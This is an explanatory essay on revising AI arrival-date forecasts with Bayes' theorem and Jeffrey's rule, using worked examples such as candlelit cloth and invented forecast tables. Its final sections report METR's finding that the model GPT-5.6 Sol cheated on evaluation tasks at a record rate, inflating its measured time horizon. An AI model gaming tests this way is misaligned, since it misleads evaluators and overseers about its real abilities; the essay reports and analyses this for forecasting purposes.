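# Updating AI timeline forecasts when the evidence has no explicit likelihood

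## Arrival-date forecasts, Bayes' theorem and what a missing likelihood is

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of ability. Forecasters revise these distributions often because new systems come out every few weeks, and each seems to give some evidence about how far off that date is. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, determines how much to revise the forecast, provided the forecaster can say how probable the evidence was under each possible arrival date. That probability is the likelihood. For most evidence about AI, nobody can state the likelihood with confidence, so forecasters have to use some other assumption in its place.

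### Reading an arrival-date distribution

An arrival-date distribution assigns a probability to each date when AI might reach a named milestone, and to the possibility that it never does. Suppose a forecaster writing in late 2026 rules out arrival that year and divides the remaining possibilities into four date ranges and "never".

| Arrival | Probability | Running total | Hazard in first year of range |
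|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 15% | 15% | 5.0% |
| 2030–2034 | 25% | 40% | 5.9% |
| 2035–2044 | 30% | 70% | 5.0% |
| 2045 or later | 20% | 90% | – |
| Never | 10% | – | – |

The running total is the cumulative curve, which gives the probability of arrival by the end of each range. It levels off at 90% because the remaining 10% is assigned to "never". The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, which here falls in 2035–2044. If the forecaster spreads each range's probability evenly over its years, the crossing comes a third of the way through that range, in the spring of 2038.

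The hazard is the probability that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. For 2035 that is 3 percentage points out of the 60 still left, or 5%. For 2044 it is 3 out of 33, or 9.1%. The hazard nearly doubles even though each year has the same 3 points, because the probability still left shrinks with each year that passes without an arrival.

Real distributions tend to have a longer tail. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a simulation of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, Eli Lifland put the 10th percentile of his timeline at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile, but the 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median. These figures are from his all-things-considered forecast, which he made by adjusting the model's output using his own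 judgement.

With a tail like that, the difference between two median dates can be far from the median time between the events. Suppose a first milestone takes either one year (probability 60%) or twenty (40%), and a second follows after a further, independent delay with the same odds. The median of each delay is one year. But both delays are short in only 36% of cases, so the median wait for the second milestone is 21 years, which is 20 years longer than the median wait for the first. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, describes a milder case in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). His medians for two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, while his median time from one to the other, if the first comes before 2035, is around 1.75 years. Part of that difference comes from his view that an early first milestone tends to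 be followed by faster progress.

### The milestones and the time horizon

A forecast distribution means little until its milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and people checked, cites the survey.

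Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used narrower targets. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The same group uses the name top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) for a system that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Greenblatt forecasts full AI R&D automation, in which AI does the research and engineering of AI development so well that dismissing every human would slow the work by only about 5%. He distinguishes this from a weaker condition he calls parity, in which a company would do better to lose all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. In early 2026 he gave a 30% probability to parity by the end of 2028 and perhaps 26% to full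 automation by then, so the choice of definition changed the forecast by about four points.

Much of the evidence in these forecasts consists of time horizons, a measure that the evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. The paper gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about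 every seven months since 2019.

The figure measures task difficulty and, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, does not show how long an AI can work alone. It also does not mean the AI has even odds on every task of that length. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than those who know the code. Since May 2026, METR has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

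### A revision with every likelihood stated

Let A and B be two arrival ranges and E the evidence. In odds form, Bayes' theorem is

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The last fraction is the Bayes factor, the likelihood under A divided by the likelihood under B. It multiplies the forecaster's prior odds.

Suppose that in December 2026 a laboratory gives its newest system a fixed software project that would take a skilled engineer a month, and the system finishes it unaided. Before the test, the forecaster wrote down how probable this success would be under each arrival range.

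| Arrival | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 15% | 60% | 9% | 32.1% |
| 2030–2034 | 25% | 40% | 10% | 35.7% |
| 2035–2044 | 30% | 20% | 6% | 21.4% |
| 2045 or later | 20% | 10% | 2% | 7.1% |
| Never | 10% | 10% | 1% | 3.6% |

The products add up to 28%, the forecaster's overall probability of success, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The median moves from the spring of 2038 to the middle of 2032. The Bayes factor for the first range against the third is 60/20, or 3, which turns odds of 1 to 2 into odds of 3 to 2. Only the ratios between likelihoods affect the result, so halving every likelihood would leave the last column unchanged.

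Each likelihood in the table is a weighted average over the ways AI could arrive in that period. In 2030–2034, AI might arrive through steady progress, in which case success in 2026 had, say, a 70% chance, or through a late breakthrough after a slow patch, in which case it had a 10% chance. If the two paths are equally probable given arrival in those years, the average is the table's 40%. If the late breakthrough is four times as probable as steady progress, the average is 22%.

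### Why the likelihood is usually missing

A forecast of "AGI in 2031" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across the board) implies nothing about a benchmark score in 2026 until someone adds an account of how AI gets there. Few forecasters have worked out such accounts, let alone assigned weights to them. The forum essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that most of the work of updating lies in this step. A forecaster has to understand each hypothesis, including those they think unlikely, in enough mechanical detail to reason as if it were true. This is easy for a bent coin or a sick patient, because the worlds to be imagined are almost exactly like our own. Doing it for another person's view of how AI will develop is probably harder than describing that view well enough for the person to accept the description.

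One reader commented under the essay that this is just what clear thinking on any topic requires. That seems right, and it means Bayes' theorem is no substitute for the thinking. The essay is less convincing when it treats priors as dispensable on the grounds that people can exchange likelihood ratios and leave the rest to prediction markets. The two stories above are a partial counterexample, because the weights inside a hypothesis are also priors, and changing them changes the likelihood.

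Forecasters often describe what they would expect to see in one scenario without giving the probabilities a likelihood comparison needs. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that very fast progress that year might have looked like a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. That had not happened, and he moved his forecast later. He did not say how probable an eight-hour horizon was if progress was very fast, or how probable the shortfall was if progress was slower.

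The evidence may be of a kind that nobody could have listed in advance. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder (AC) from three years to one year, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model. He might have some idea how probable it was that he would feel so impressed if an AC were still fifteen years away, but an outsider has none.

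Other people's opinions are a little easier to treat as evidence. AI Futures Project gave some weight to AI-company researchers who expect automated AI research soon. It reasoned in a footnote that if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some do expect it is some evidence in favour. The direction of this update is right, because if the absence of a signal would lower a probability, its presence must raise it. The size of the update depends on how many researchers would expect an AC by 2029 even if it were far off. The group doesn't estimate that number and says only that it does not put much weight on the researchers' claims.

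Arguments are a stranger kind of evidence because they report no new event. Bayes' theorem describes a reasoner who already sees everything that follows from his beliefs and so can learn nothing from a proof or a better model, but actual forecasters learn a great deal from both. AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that improvements to its own model had moved its median for full coding automation about three to five years later, more than the new empirical evidence had. Greenblatt says his 2026 estimates shifted moderately within a week after he thought about them a bit more.

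Even when a forecaster can assign a Bayes factor to each signal, the factors can be multiplied only if the signals are independent within each hypothesis. Two independent signals with a factor of 3 each give a combined factor of 9, but if the second was bound to follow from the first, the combined factor is still 3. In the forum essay's example, a theory of AI should lose some credibility if it did not lead anyone to expect GPT-4, or the success of human feedback in controlling its behaviour. It should not lose more each time researchers find another way of steering language models, since on nearly any theory the later techniques were probable once the first had worked. A forecaster who recalls a dozen developments that all pointed the same way may have counted a single judgement twelve times. Similarly, more useful AI speeds up AI research, but Greenblatt does not count this effect as new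 evidence because he had already built it into his timelines.

Sarma and colleagues treat the move towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The procedures are independent, but survey respondents, traders and modellers have all seen the same AI releases, and many have presumably read one another. Their agreement should therefore count for less than three independent observations would.

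A list of all dates plus "never" must include the true outcome, but the scenarios behind those dates, which supply the likelihoods, may not include what actually happens. "Something I have not considered" makes no specific predictions, so it has no likelihood of its own. The forum essay recommends finding at least one concrete hypothesis, and ideally two, that explain most of the evidence before updating; a detective who cannot imagine how anyone committed the murder cannot judge how strongly a clue implicates a given suspect. Timeline forecasters tend to account for unlisted possibilities by adjusting their forecasts by hand. Lifland moved his model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

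### Coherence and accuracy

A revision made without likelihoods can still go wrong in more than one way. First, the probabilities that someone holds at one time must be consistent with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this norm Probabilism: no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to one, and the probability of a compound possibility is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. A forecaster who gives 40% to arrival by 2030 and 35% to arrival by 2035 violates it, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. That forecaster should be willing to pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the milestone arrives by 2030, and $65 for a ticket worth $100 if it has not arrived by 2035. The two tickets cost $105 and at most one pays, so the forecaster loses at least $5. The forecasts are also less accurate than they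 could be, since giving 37.5% to both deadlines makes the total squared error smaller whatever happens.

Someone can pass that test before and after revising their probabilities and still revise them badly. The standard norm for revision is conditionalisation, which sets the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero and scales up the others by a common factor, so that the ratios among them stay the same. The revision in the second table is consistent with this norm. If the forecaster had stated those likelihoods and then jumped to 50% for 2027–2029, they would clearly have violated it.

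Without stated likelihoods, it is nearly impossible to show that a revision violates Bayes' theorem. For any two distributions that give every possibility some probability, some set of likelihoods leads from the first to the second. Dividing each new probability by the old one gives those likelihoods, up to a common scale. For example, moving from 15% to 30% for arrival by 2029 amounts to treating the evidence as 2.4 times as probable if the milestone arrives by then as if it does not. A reader can question whether 2.4 is believable, but the two distributions alone cannot refute it. A check therefore needs something more, such as the fixed conditional probabilities of Jeffrey's rule or a long series of revisions. Such a series can be tested against conservation of expected evidence, which requires today's probability to equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how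 likely each seems today.

Accuracy depends on what happens, so a forecaster can be coherent, revise exactly as Bayes' theorem requires and still be badly wrong because the likelihoods were wrong, while someone with incoherent probabilities can name the right year. Each of these milestones arrives at most once, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. For now, forecasters can be scored only on nearer events such as benchmark results, and someone who predicts those well may still be wrong about what they imply for the arrival date.

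## Jeffrey's rule: a cloth seen by candlelight and an unclear capability measurement

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out how someone can revise their beliefs after an experience for which they have no likelihood. His example is a man who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green to him, though it could be blue or, less probably, violet. Looking raises his probability for green from 30% to 70%, and lowers blue from 30% to 25% and violet from 40% to 5%.

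The man hasn't become certain of any statement about the cloth, so he can't conditionalise on one. In principle, he could conditionalise on an exact description of the light that reached his eyes, but he had no probability for that description before he looked, and he probably couldn't put it into words afterwards. Jeffrey makes the same point in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* with the example of a recording. A listener who doesn't know whether Olivier or Gielgud is reading may come to think one of them more likely without being able to say what in the voice led them to think so.

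The man also wants to know whether the cloth will sell tomorrow. He puts the chance at 40% if it is green, 40% if it is blue and 80% if it is violet.

| Colour | Before | After | Chance of sale given colour | Sale and colour, before | Sale and colour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 30% | 70% | 40% | 12% | 28% |
| Blue | 30% | 25% | 40% | 12% | 10% |
| Violet | 40% | 5% | 80% | 32% | 4% |
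| Total | 100% | 100% | – | 56% | 42% |

The chance of a sale falls from 56% to 42%. Green and blue cloth sell equally well, so only the drop in the probability that the cloth is violet affects this result.

### The rule and rigidity

Let the cells E₁, …, Eₙ form a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Here they are the three colours. Let P be the old probabilities and P′ the new ones. For any proposition A, coherence alone requires

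$$P'(A) = \sum_i P'(A \mid E_i)\,P'(E_i)$$

This is the law of total probability, and it relates the new probabilities only to each other. The link to the old ones is a further condition called rigidity, which requires the evidence to leave every probability conditional on a cell as it was:

$$P'(A \mid E_i) = P(A \mid E_i) \quad \text{for every } A \text{ and every cell } E_i$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives Jeffrey's rule:

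$$P'(A) = \sum_i P(A \mid E_i)\,P'(E_i)$$

If one cell gets a new probability of 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalisation. Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, insists that anyone who uses the rule must judge what the new probabilities of the cells are and that rigidity holds. Both judgements must rest on the person's total evidence.

The rule multiplies the probability of every possibility inside a cell by the cell's new probability divided by its old one. In the example, that factor is 7/3 for green cloth, 5/6 for blue and 1/8 for violet. Forecasters who reweight the runs of a simulation do the same multiplication. The ratios between probabilities inside a cell stay the same, but the probability of a cell given some other event can change a great deal. Before the man looked, the probability that the cloth was violet, given that it would sell, was 32/56,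 or 57%. Afterwards it was 4/42, or just under 10%.

A cell can contain several possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. In *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018), the computer scientist Bart Jacobs discusses an object that is red, blue or green with probability 20% each, or yellow with probability 40%. After a glimpse in a dim room, an observer gives 70% to "green or blue" and 30% to "red or yellow". Jeffrey's rule divides each total in the old proportions, so green and blue get 35% each, red gets 10% and yellow gets 20%. Yellow is still twice as probable as red. If yellow things look brighter than red ones in that room, and the observer saw something dark, he should not have kept that ratio.

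Rigidity can fail even when the evidence makes a cell certain. In another of Jeffrey's examples, someone draws a jelly bean from a bag in which half the green beans taste of lime and half of mint. He sees that his bean is green, but he also sees its shade, and among beans of that shade mint is twice as common as lime. His probability for mint should now be 2/3, although his probability for mint given green was 1/2 before the draw. He could restore rigidity by using shades instead of colours as his cells. Because of such cases, Jeffrey allows conditionalisation on a proposition only if the person fully believes it and its relevance to everything else is unchanged.

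We can also state rigidity in terms of the missing likelihood. Jeffrey's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem when all the possibilities within each cell made the evidence equally probable. The man must assume that his visual experience was equally probable for green cloth that will sell tomorrow and green cloth that won't, but he doesn't need to know what that probability was. The assumption is false if the shopkeeper brings out by candlelight only the pieces that customers turned down during the day, because being shown a piece is then a sign that it sells slowly. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) studies agents who take account of how their observations come about, and finds the required condition hard to satisfy in general when different observations can concern different partitions. If every possible observation concerns the same partition, at least some priors satisfy it.

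The choice of partition therefore matters a great deal, and a forecaster who chooses it after seeing the evidence can justify almost any update. Caprio and Gong (2021), in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, note that for any old and new distributions, one can reconstruct a partition on which Jeffrey's rule turns the old one into the new one. In the simplest case, each possibility gets its own cell, and rigidity holds trivially. The rule restricts forecasters only if they choose coarser cells before seeing the evidence.

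### The closest distribution

The same rule follows from the idea that a revision should change no more than the evidence requires. A standard measure of how far a new distribution has moved from an old one is relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_w P'(w)\,\log\frac{P'(w)}{P(w)}$$

The sum runs over all the individual possibilities w. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For any partition it splits into two parts:

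$$D(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_i P'(E_i)\log\frac{P'(E_i)}{P(E_i)} \;+\; \sum_i P'(E_i)\,D\big(P'(\cdot \mid E_i)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid E_i)\big)$$

The sum on the left depends only on the cell probabilities, which the evidence has fixed. The sum on the right averages the changes in the conditional probabilities within the cells. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if those conditional probabilities stay the same in every live cell, which is rigidity. So Jeffrey's rule gives the distribution closest to the old one among all those with the new cell probabilities. For the cloth, the distance with natural logarithms is 0.444. If the man also raised his probability of a sale given green from 40% to 50%, the distance would be 0.458.

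Yu (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence*, presents Jeffrey's rule as a way to find the nearest distribution that satisfies the new constraints. Giffin (2008), in *Maximum Entropy*, derives both Bayes' rule and Jeffrey's rule from the minimisation, which he regards as the universal method for processing information.

Wagner thinks the agreement between Jeffrey's rule and minimising relative entropy is a coincidence. His argument concerns evidence that puts only lower bounds on the new probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a third each to early, middle and late arrival of some milestone. She then gets a garbled message from a source she trusts completely, and thinks it equally likely that the message was "not late" or "not early". If she knew which it was, she would drop the excluded range and keep the other two equally probable. Averaging over the two readings gives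 25% early, 50% middle and 25% late, which is what Wagner's extension of Jeffrey's rule recommends. Her new distribution must give at least 50% each to "early or middle" and "middle or late". Her old distribution already gives each 67%, so minimising relative entropy leaves it unchanged. That seems clearly wrong, because both readings of the message favour the middle range.

A defender of the minimisation could reply that the forecaster described her evidence badly and should have included the two readings among the constraints. That would repair the example, but listing the right constraints is no easier than judging whether rigidity holds. The minimisation would also leave the man with the jelly bean at 50% for mint if his only constraint was that the bean is green. So the closeness result is a good reason to use Jeffrey's rule when the evidence concerns only the cells, but it doesn't help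 determine when that is the case.

### The betting arguments

Philosophers, including Brad Armendt in 1980, have also defended the rule with the kind of betting argument that shows what is wrong with incoherent deadlines. In a version for the cloth, the man puts the chance of a sale at 40% if the cloth is green before he looks at it. He plans to raise that conditional chance to 50% after looking, whatever he sees.

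A bookmaker who knows this plan can make money from him. Before he looks, she pays him $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the cloth sells. If the cloth isn't green, the ticket is void and he returns her money. After he has looked, she sells him an identical ticket for $50, which he now considers fair. If the cloth is green, the two tickets cancel out and he has lost $10. If it isn't, both tickets are void. To profit in that case too, she also charges him $1.50, before he looks, for a ticket worth $5 if the cloth is green. That price is fair given his 30% probability that it is green. He now loses $6.50 if the cloth is green and $1.50 if it is not.

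Brian Skyrms argued in 1987 that Jeffrey's rule has the same standing for an uncertain change over a partition as conditionalisation has for learning that a proposition is true. Following Jeffrey's rule is enough to avoid a sure loss of this kind, though it isn't the only way.

The bookmaker's scheme works because she knows in advance which way the man's conditional probability will move. If candlelight might raise it to 50% or lower it to 30%, with an average of 40%, she doesn't know whether to buy or sell. The man with the jelly bean changes his probability for mint given green, but he can't be exploited either, because nobody knew before he drew the bean which shade it would be. The arguments therefore establish that rigidity cannot fail in a way the person plans for, but not that it holds for a given experience. Caprio and Gong show that if rigidity holds, Jeffrey's rule follows from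 coherence.

The bets also don't determine which new probabilities to give the cells. The main limit on these probabilities is conservation of expected evidence, which is related to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle.

### The order of the evidence

Suppose an engineer starts at 50% for the claim that a new AI system can complete a certain project. One colleague's report leads him to raise his probability to 70%, and another's then leads him to lower it to 60%. Under Jeffrey's rule, he ends at 60%. If he had read the reports in the opposite order and each had led him to the same probability as before, he would have ended at 70%. Critics object that the order in which he reads the reports should make no difference.

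The order of the reports makes no difference if he states each one as a Bayes factor. Moving from even odds to 70% takes a factor of 7/3, and moving from even odds to 60% takes 3/2. Their product is 7/2, which moves him from even odds to 78% in either order. Two reports that each support the claim now leave him more confident than either would alone, as they should if they are independent.

The usual defence of the rule is that the numbers in the objection describe different evidence in the two orders. A new cell probability in Jeffrey's rule is a final judgement that takes everything into account, including the earlier reports. When the engineer goes from 70% down to 60%, his odds fall from 7/3 to 3/2, a factor of 9/14, so he has treated the report as evidence against the claim. When he goes from 50% up to 60%, his odds rise by a factor of 3/2, so he has treated it as evidence in favour.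 This defence seems right, but it means that someone who wants to pass on what a single report showed can't do it by quoting the probability he ended up with.

Hartry Field proposed a different input in 1978. He gave each experience a number α that measures how strongly it supports a proposition E, whatever the person believed before:

$$P'(E) = \frac{P(E)\,e^{\alpha}}{P(E)\,e^{\alpha} + P(\text{not-}E)\,e^{-\alpha}}$$

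This multiplies the odds on E by e to the power 2α, so α is half the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor. The engineer's two reports have α values of about 0.42 and 0.20. The order of the reports doesn't matter because their α values are added together.

Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that on this account someone could become nearly certain just by repeating the same observation. If a look at the cloth has an α of 0.42 for green, a second look in the same dim light gives the same experience and so has the same α. Starting from 50%, the man would go to 70%, 84%, 93% and 97%, and after ten looks, above 99.9%. Yet he would have learned almost nothing after the first look, because if the candle made a blue cloth look green, it would do so every time.

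Garber's objection refutes the idea that an experience has the same strength wherever it occurs. Bayes factors still work, because the factor for a second look must take the first into account. If the second impression was almost certain to match the first whatever the cloth's colour, its factor is close to 1.

Wagner later proved a theorem about when the order of revisions does not affect the result. Suppose two people with the same prior revise on the same two partitions in opposite orders. They end with the same distribution if each revision has the same Bayes factors between its cells in both orders. Under mild conditions, equal Bayes factors are also necessary. Jeffrey had suggested using the ratio of new to old probability instead, but this does not work in general. In the engineer's case, these ratios are 1.4 and 1.2 for the claim and 0.6 and 0.8 for its negation. Multiplying the prior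 by them gives 84% for the claim and 24% for its negation, which add up to 108%.

Updating on a second partition can also change the result of the first update. Suppose the man settles on 70% for green and then decides that the cloth is probably silk. If silk in this shop is mostly violet, his probability for green drops below 70% again. Giffin discusses when to apply such constraints one after another and when to impose them together. The choice presumably depends on whether the man still stands by his 70% after learning about the fabric. The engineer's two figures can't be imposed together, since no distribution gives the same claim both 70% and 60%.

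### Virtual evidence

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, found a way to use Bayes' theorem in such cases. In his method, called virtual evidence, the observer adds an imaginary event to the model, such as "the cloth looked the way it did", and states how probable it was under each cell relative to the others. The observer then conditionalises on this event as if it had been observed. As Yu notes, Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche showed in 2005 that specifying likelihood ratios lets one convert between virtual evidence and Jeffrey's rule. Dividing each cell's new probability under Jeffrey's rule by its old one gives the relative likelihoods for Pearl's method. For the cloth, these are 7/3 for green, 5/6 for blue and 1/8 for violet, or 56 to 20 to 3.

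The two methods give different results when a second person wants to use the man's judgment. Suppose that before the candlelight his partner thought the cloth was 10% likely to be green, 10% blue and 80% violet. If she adopts his final colour probabilities, she gets 70%, 25% and 5%, and her own prior has no effect. If she adopts his likelihood ratios, she gets 56% green, 20% blue and 24% violet. If she agrees with him on the chance of a sale given each colour, her probability of a sale is 42% with the first method and about 50% with the second. Using the ratios is better if she trusts his eyesight but has her own reasons for expecting violet.

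*Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (Jacobs, 2024) compares the methods when there are several pieces of evidence, a case where they can give very different answers. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. A patient takes the test ten times and gets seven positives. If the errors are independent, each positive multiplies the odds of disease by 4 and each negative divides them by 4. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 28:1, a probability of 97%. Someone might instead read "seven out of ten" as a 70% probability of a positive test and apply Jeffrey's rule. The chance of disease is 31% given one positive and 3% given one negative, and the weighted average is 22%.

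Both calculations are correct, but for different kinds of evidence. The 22% is right for a patient who took one test and is 70% sure that the blurred printout was positive, but wrong for a patient with ten clear results. A forecaster who thinks that "about 70% of the signs point to short timelines" and makes 70% his new probability is treating his evidence like the blurred printout, though it may be more like the ten tests.

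### Where the new probabilities come from

Jeffrey's rule also takes the new cell probabilities as given, which is at least as serious an objection as the one about order. The rule can be used to calculate the chance of a sale from the probabilities of the colours, but not to work out those probabilities from what the man saw by candlelight. That was the hard part of his problem, so a critic can say the rule leaves out the interesting work. The physicist E. T. Jaynes dismissed the rule as an "ad hockery".

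Caprio and Gong describe a case in which the new probabilities have a reasonable source. A hospital plans three trials of a new operation, and a colleague reports that another hospital did 100 and succeeded in 80. This report does not correspond to any event among the possible outcomes of the three trials. But the doctors can partition those outcomes by number of successes and treat their three operations as a random draw from the other hospital's 100. That gives 51% for three successes, 39% for two, 9% for one and under 1% for none. They have no reason to think failure more probable in one trial than another, so under rigidity they divide the 39% equally and give 13% to "only the first operation fails". If the report had added that most of the 20 failures came early, before the surgeons had practice, the equal division would no longer be valid.

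The same authors propose setting cell probabilities mechanically, by taking a weighted average of the old probability and the frequency in the data. The calculation is repeatable, but the agent must still use judgement to choose the weights, which determine how easily the data can move him. The result can also depend, once again, on the order of the evidence. Someone who starts at 50%, keeps the weight at one half and sees frequencies of 70% and then 60% ends at 60%. In the opposite order he ends at 62.5%.

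A common mistake is to use the reliability of a source as the new probability. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that a laboratory has a certain capability, and hears a rumour that would have moved him to 70% if he had started at 50%. Setting his probability to 70% would make him less confident, even though the rumour supports the claim. He should instead multiply his prior odds of 4 to 1 by the rumour's factor of 7/3, which gives a probability of about 90%.

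Jeffrey's rule also cannot raise a probability from zero. *Imaginary Kinematics* (Marchetti and Antonucci, 2018) describes a swimmer who is certain that all swans are white or grey, then hears from a sailor that there are black ones on the lake. To give black swans a positive probability, she would have to divide by their old probability, which is zero, so the rule is undefined. A timeline forecaster can avoid this by giving at least a small probability to every date range and capability level that he might later have to take seriously.

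The best reply to the objection is that Bayes' theorem doesn't supply its inputs either, since someone has to choose the prior and the likelihoods. Jeffrey's rule reduces the revision of a whole distribution to a few judgements about cells, which a forecaster may be able to make even when he can't state likelihoods. That is useful even if each judgement is a guess. But likelihoods are easier for other people to check, because a forecaster can write them down before the evidence arrives. He chooses the new cell probabilities only afterwards, when he may already know what conclusion he would like. A partial remedy is to convert those probabilities into Bayes factors and ask whether the factors are believable.

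### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 forecasters received a capability measurement that was unclear, like the colour of a cloth seen by candlelight. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating means raising the score in ways the task doesn't allow instead of doing the work. The model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

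| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and 270 hours is far beyond what the task suite can measure reliably. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. METR concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art and that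 Sol would not fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a leading company would keep over its software engineers, arrives by the end of 2030. He has no likelihood for three contradictory measurements, but he can divide the possible values of Sol's true time horizon into ranges. The true time horizon is the one METR would find if it had enough long tasks and the model couldn't cheat. Every percentage in the next table is invented.

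| True 50% horizon | AC by 2030, given this range | Before | If he trusts 11.3 hours | If he trusts 71 hours | If he trusts 270 hours | His own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 hours | 30% | 15% | 20% | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| 8–16 hours | 40% | 40% | 50% | 4% | 1% | 45% |
| 16–64 hours | 50% | 35% | 29% | 41% | 9% | 30% |
| Over 64 hours | 70% | 10% | 1% | 54% | 90% | 15% |
| **AC by 2030** | – | **45%** | **41%** | **60%** | **68%** | **46.5%** |

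Jeffrey's rule gives the bottom row. Using his own judgement, for example, the result is 0.10 × 30% + 0.45 × 40% + 0.30 × 50% + 0.15 × 70%, or 46.5%. The answers range from 41% to 68%, and the rule provides no way to choose among them. The objection about where the new probabilities come from therefore concerns a spread of 27 percentage points here.

Bayes factors help to narrow the range. Trusting the 270-hour figure means multiplying the probability that Sol's horizon is over 64 hours by 9 and the probability that it is 8–16 hours by 1/40. This treats METR's post as 360 times as probable in the first case as in the second, which is hard to believe, because a model with a 12-hour horizon that cheated often enough could have produced the same results. His own judgement implies a factor of about 1.3 between the same two ranges, a modest update that suits a measurement compatible with nearly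 any horizon above five hours.

METR based its conclusion that Sol is close to the state of the art partly on the long-term trend, which the forecaster presumably used to set his "before" column. If he gave that conclusion a separate Bayes factor, he would count the trend twice. Jeffrey's rule makes this mistake easier to avoid because he states one final figure for each range and can check whether it reflects all he knows, with the trend counted once.

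### Cheating and the chance of an Automated Coder

All these calculations leave the second column of the table unchanged. That assumes METR's post bears on the date of an AC only as evidence about Sol's true horizon. But the post also reports a record rate of detected cheating. An AI that often cheats needs people to check its work, and they may be the same engineers a company hoped to replace. If so, the chance of an AC by 2030 should go down within every range.

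On the other hand, developers may find cheating easier to correct than a lack of skill, and finding a way around a task can take real ability. If cheating also inflated earlier models' scores without anyone noticing, then the forecaster has been wrong about how horizons relate to useful work, and it is less clear which way he should revise his forecast. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the record rate may come from the test.

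Suppose he decides that frequent cheating is, on balance, bad news for an AC. He can use finer cells, as the man with the jelly bean did. Each cell combines a horizon range with whether Sol is strongly inclined to cheat. Before the post, he gave a one-third probability, in every range, that Sol was strongly inclined to cheat. These figures are invented too.

| True 50% horizon | AC by 2030 if strongly inclined to cheat | AC by 2030 if not | Average before the post |
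|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 hours | 27% | 31.5% | 30% |
| 8–16 hours | 35% | 42.5% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 43% | 53.5% | 50% |
| Over 64 hours | 58% | 76% | 70% |

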